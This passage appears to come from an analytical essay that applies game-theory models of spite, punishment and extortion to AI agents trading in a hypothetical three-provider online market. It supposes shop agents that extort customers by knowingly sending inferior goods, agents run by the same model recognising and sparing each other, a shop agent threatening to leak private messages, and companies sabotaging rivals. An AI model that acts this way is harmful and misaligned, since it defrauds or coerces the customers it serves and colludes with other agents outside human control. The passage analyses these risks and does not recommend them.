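More direct harm doesn't always require small numbers either. In *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite under isolation by distance*, individuals in local populations of 50 evolved to damage the environment that later generations would live in, even though doing so also harmed themselves and they didn't choose their victims. In *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021) found that behaviour that harms both the player and others can also emerge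 when players change their partners as well as their behaviour.

Punishment comes closer to a threat, because the target can avoid it by behaving differently. It can also work against cooperation. *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (2012) considers antisocial punishers, who defect and reduce their own payoff to harm cooperators. These punishers made it harder for cooperation and the punishment of defectors to become established. Both kinds of punishment did better as they became more common, so the result depended strongly on the starting mix of strategies. AI agents that punish refusal might also be hard to displace once they are common, even if they could not have spread from a single agent.

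These models cover harm under many conditions and don't yield a single critical population size. Having fewer competitors usually favours harm, but recognition, delayed effects and changing networks can sustain it in larger populations.

### A market with three providers

Suppose three companies provide the AI agents that run nearly all online shops, and thousands of customers use their own AI agents to buy from these shops. A shop's agent cooperates by delivering the promised quality, and a customer's agent cooperates by paying promptly and in full. An extortionate shop would cooperate often enough to keep customers paying, but it would sometimes send inferior goods to customers who had cooperated.

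| Assumption in the models | In this market | Effect on extortion by shops |
|---|---|---|
| The same partners meet repeatedly | True of weekly orders, false of single purchases | Possible only with regular customers |
| Players copy the highest earner | Companies copy a rival that profits from extortion | Helps at first, but defection earns even more until customers react |
| Many independent strategies | Only three among the shops, which don't buy from each other | Helps, because extortioners don't meet |
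| Similar speeds of adaptation | Companies change their agents rarely, while customers' agents adapt after each order | Helps the shops |
| No recognition of kind | Shops can identify customers, and customers can identify shops | Unclear: shops can target those who give in, and customers can warn each other |

Extortion looks more plausible here than it would in a large, mixed population. The main obstacle is that customers can leave, which the basic models don't allow. With χ = 2, a cooperative customer earns 1.14 points a round from an extortionate shop and 2 from a fair one. Extortion would therefore last only if all three companies practised it, if switching were expensive, or if customers couldn't tell extortionate shops from fair ones.

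A customer who refuses extortion alone has little influence on a company with thousands of customers. But if one developer supplies the agents of many customers, a single update could make them all refuse at once. If these agents withhold cooperation from extortionate companies, cooperate fully with fair ones, and serve more than one customer in eight, a company earns more by dealing fairly than by extorting with χ = 2. The developer's customers would share the losses from refusing, so none of them could gain by leaving refusal to the others.

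The result would be different if the same model ran both the shops and the customers' agents. If that model tended to extort, the agents on both sides of each sale would do so, and both would end up with nothing unless they recognised and spared each other.

None of this would protect a customer if a shop threatened to publish her private messages unless she paid. The shop would need only one meeting, and she could lose far more than the value of any future trade. The companies might also harm each other. Under Patel and colleagues' condition, sabotage that costs a company $1 million improves its competitive position if it costs its two rivals more than $2 million in total. With 50 competing companies, the rivals' total losses would have to exceed $49 million.
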